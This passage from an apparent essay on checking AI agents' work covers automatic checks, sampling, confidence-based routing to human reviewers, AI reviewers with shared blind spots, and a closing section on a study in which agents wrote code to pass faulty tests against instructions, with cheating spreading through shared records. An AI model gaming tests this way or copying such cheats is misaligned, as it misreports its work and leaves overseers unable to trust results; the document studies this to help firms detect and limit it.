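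Programmers who rebuild the source code of an old video game have a similar advantage. They can compile the new code and use software to compare the result with the original game. If the two match exactly, the code is right, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The comparison doesn't show whether the code is readable, just as checking a proof in Lean doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

Partial checks help even when, as with the espresso company's forecast, there is no original to compare the work with and no formal definition of a good result. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 reports right, and a program that checks totals, dates and sources rejects 15 of the 20 bad ones and none of the good ones. Of the 85 reports left, 80 are right, or about 94%. A perfect human review of those 85 would save time only if a failure wasted more than 2,100 minutes, compared with 900 minutes without the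 automatic checks.

People may trust the tests too much. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed its tests, so a firm has to measure how many failures its tests miss before it stops reading the code.

### Reading a sample

A firm that can't check everything automatically can read a sample of the work. Catalini and colleagues think sampling is inevitable because AI output can grow much faster than the number of experts. If the espresso company's agents wrote 100 reports a month, reading ten would cost a tenth as much as reading them all.

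Sampling is good at finding common faults. If 20 of the 100 reports mix up home and café machines, a random sample of ten has about a 90% chance of including at least one. If the analyst notices the fault in only half of the affected reports she reads, her chance of finding it falls to about two in three. A fault that affects only two reports has a 19% chance of appearing in the sample, so it could easily go unnoticed for months.

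The company could read a larger share of the reports when an agent is new or its model has changed, then reduce it as results accumulate. It could also limit spot-checks to work it can correct later, such as price lists, and read every report that recommends signing a lease.

### Reading only the doubtful cases

Reviewers who sample reports at random spend as much time on safe reports as on risky ones. Suppose half of the reports have a 1% chance of being bad, the other half have a 9% chance, and each failure wastes 4,400 minutes. Averaged over all reports, a perfect reviewer saves a net 100 minutes per report by reading every one and 130 by reading only the riskier half.

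This works only if the firm can tell which reports are risky. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that accepts an answer if the AI's stated confidence is above a threshold and otherwise sends it to a clinician. The study ran 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, in which the agent searches a patient's records to answer a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, aiming to show that at least 76% of final answers would be right.

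| System | Right without review | Cases sent to a clinician | Estimated share right with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% |

The two systems were about equally accurate on their own, but Sonnet 5 more reliably expressed lower confidence when it was wrong. It therefore needed about a quarter less human review and still got a better result. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so a firm can't use benchmark scores to choose a system whose confidence shows which answers need review.

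The rule didn't work well for some systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence levels, and no threshold was good enough unless it sent every case to a clinician. GLM-5.2 needed a clinician for only 10.9% of cases and reached an estimated 76.2%, but that was too close to the target to rule out luck.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians reviewing the cases would be right 90% of the time, although cases where the AI has low confidence may also be the hardest for people. They did not test this with real clinicians. Sonnet 5 would still have met the target if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, but with GPT-5.4 they would have had to be right about 81% of the time. The target is low for medicine. The figures imply that about one in six of the Sonnet 5 answers that would have gone unreviewed was wrong.

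The method is more useful than these particular results. A firm could set its own target, measure how well its own reviewers do, and test the rule on cases it hadn't used to choose the threshold. That last step is important because many rules can fail it. When the researchers chose thresholds by aiming five percentage points above each target, 95% of the resulting rules passed the final test, compared with only 46% without that margin.

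### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer's value depends on how many serious failures it catches, though its low cost makes even a mediocre one look worthwhile. On GDPval, OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% agreement between experts. That 66% is an average over all comparisons, so it doesn't measure how many serious failures the grader catches.

An AI reviewer may miss the same mistakes as the AI it is checking. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports and 50 are bad. A reviewer that independently catches 80% of bad reports would leave ten, and a second would leave two. Now suppose that 30 of the 50 contain a mistake that none of the models can detect. The first reviewer would catch 16 of the other 20, leaving 34 bad reports. The second would leave about 31, and adding more reviewers could not reduce the number below 30.

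Catalini and colleagues call this false confidence, because the share of work that appears verified rises while the work itself may get worse. They assume that shared errors are a large problem but don't estimate how large. Models rate their own output above better human work, which suggests that they share some blind spots. A firm can measure the overlap by giving the AI reviewer reports that people have already found to be bad. The failures it misses still need a person, or at least a different kind of check.

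### Cheating that spreads

Catching bad work may also not be enough when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code that gave the answer the faulty test expected, which the instructions forbade.

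When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. A success rate measured on agents working alone would have been badly wrong for the teams.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. The rejected code may have shown them a method that worked. When the record said that an audit had later reversed the acceptance of a cheat, the share of agents that copied it fell only from 96% to 68%.

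Warnings worked better, as long as nobody had already accepted the cheat. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. With one warning from an honest agent, 12 cheated, and with two warnings, 2 did. Replacing the agent also helped. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems. New agents that took over with only the old agents' notes cheated on 39%, close to the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record.

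The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other Claude models may not behave this way, since Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The rates therefore don't show how often this happens in ordinary office work.

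A firm that runs many agents can still take inexpensive precautions. It can remove rejected work from the files its agents share, give each new job to a fresh agent, and make it easy for agents to report a broken test. It should also be wary of counting every report as separate evidence. If 100 agents learned from the same accepted report, and that report took its market size from the wrong table, all 100 may repeat the mistake.
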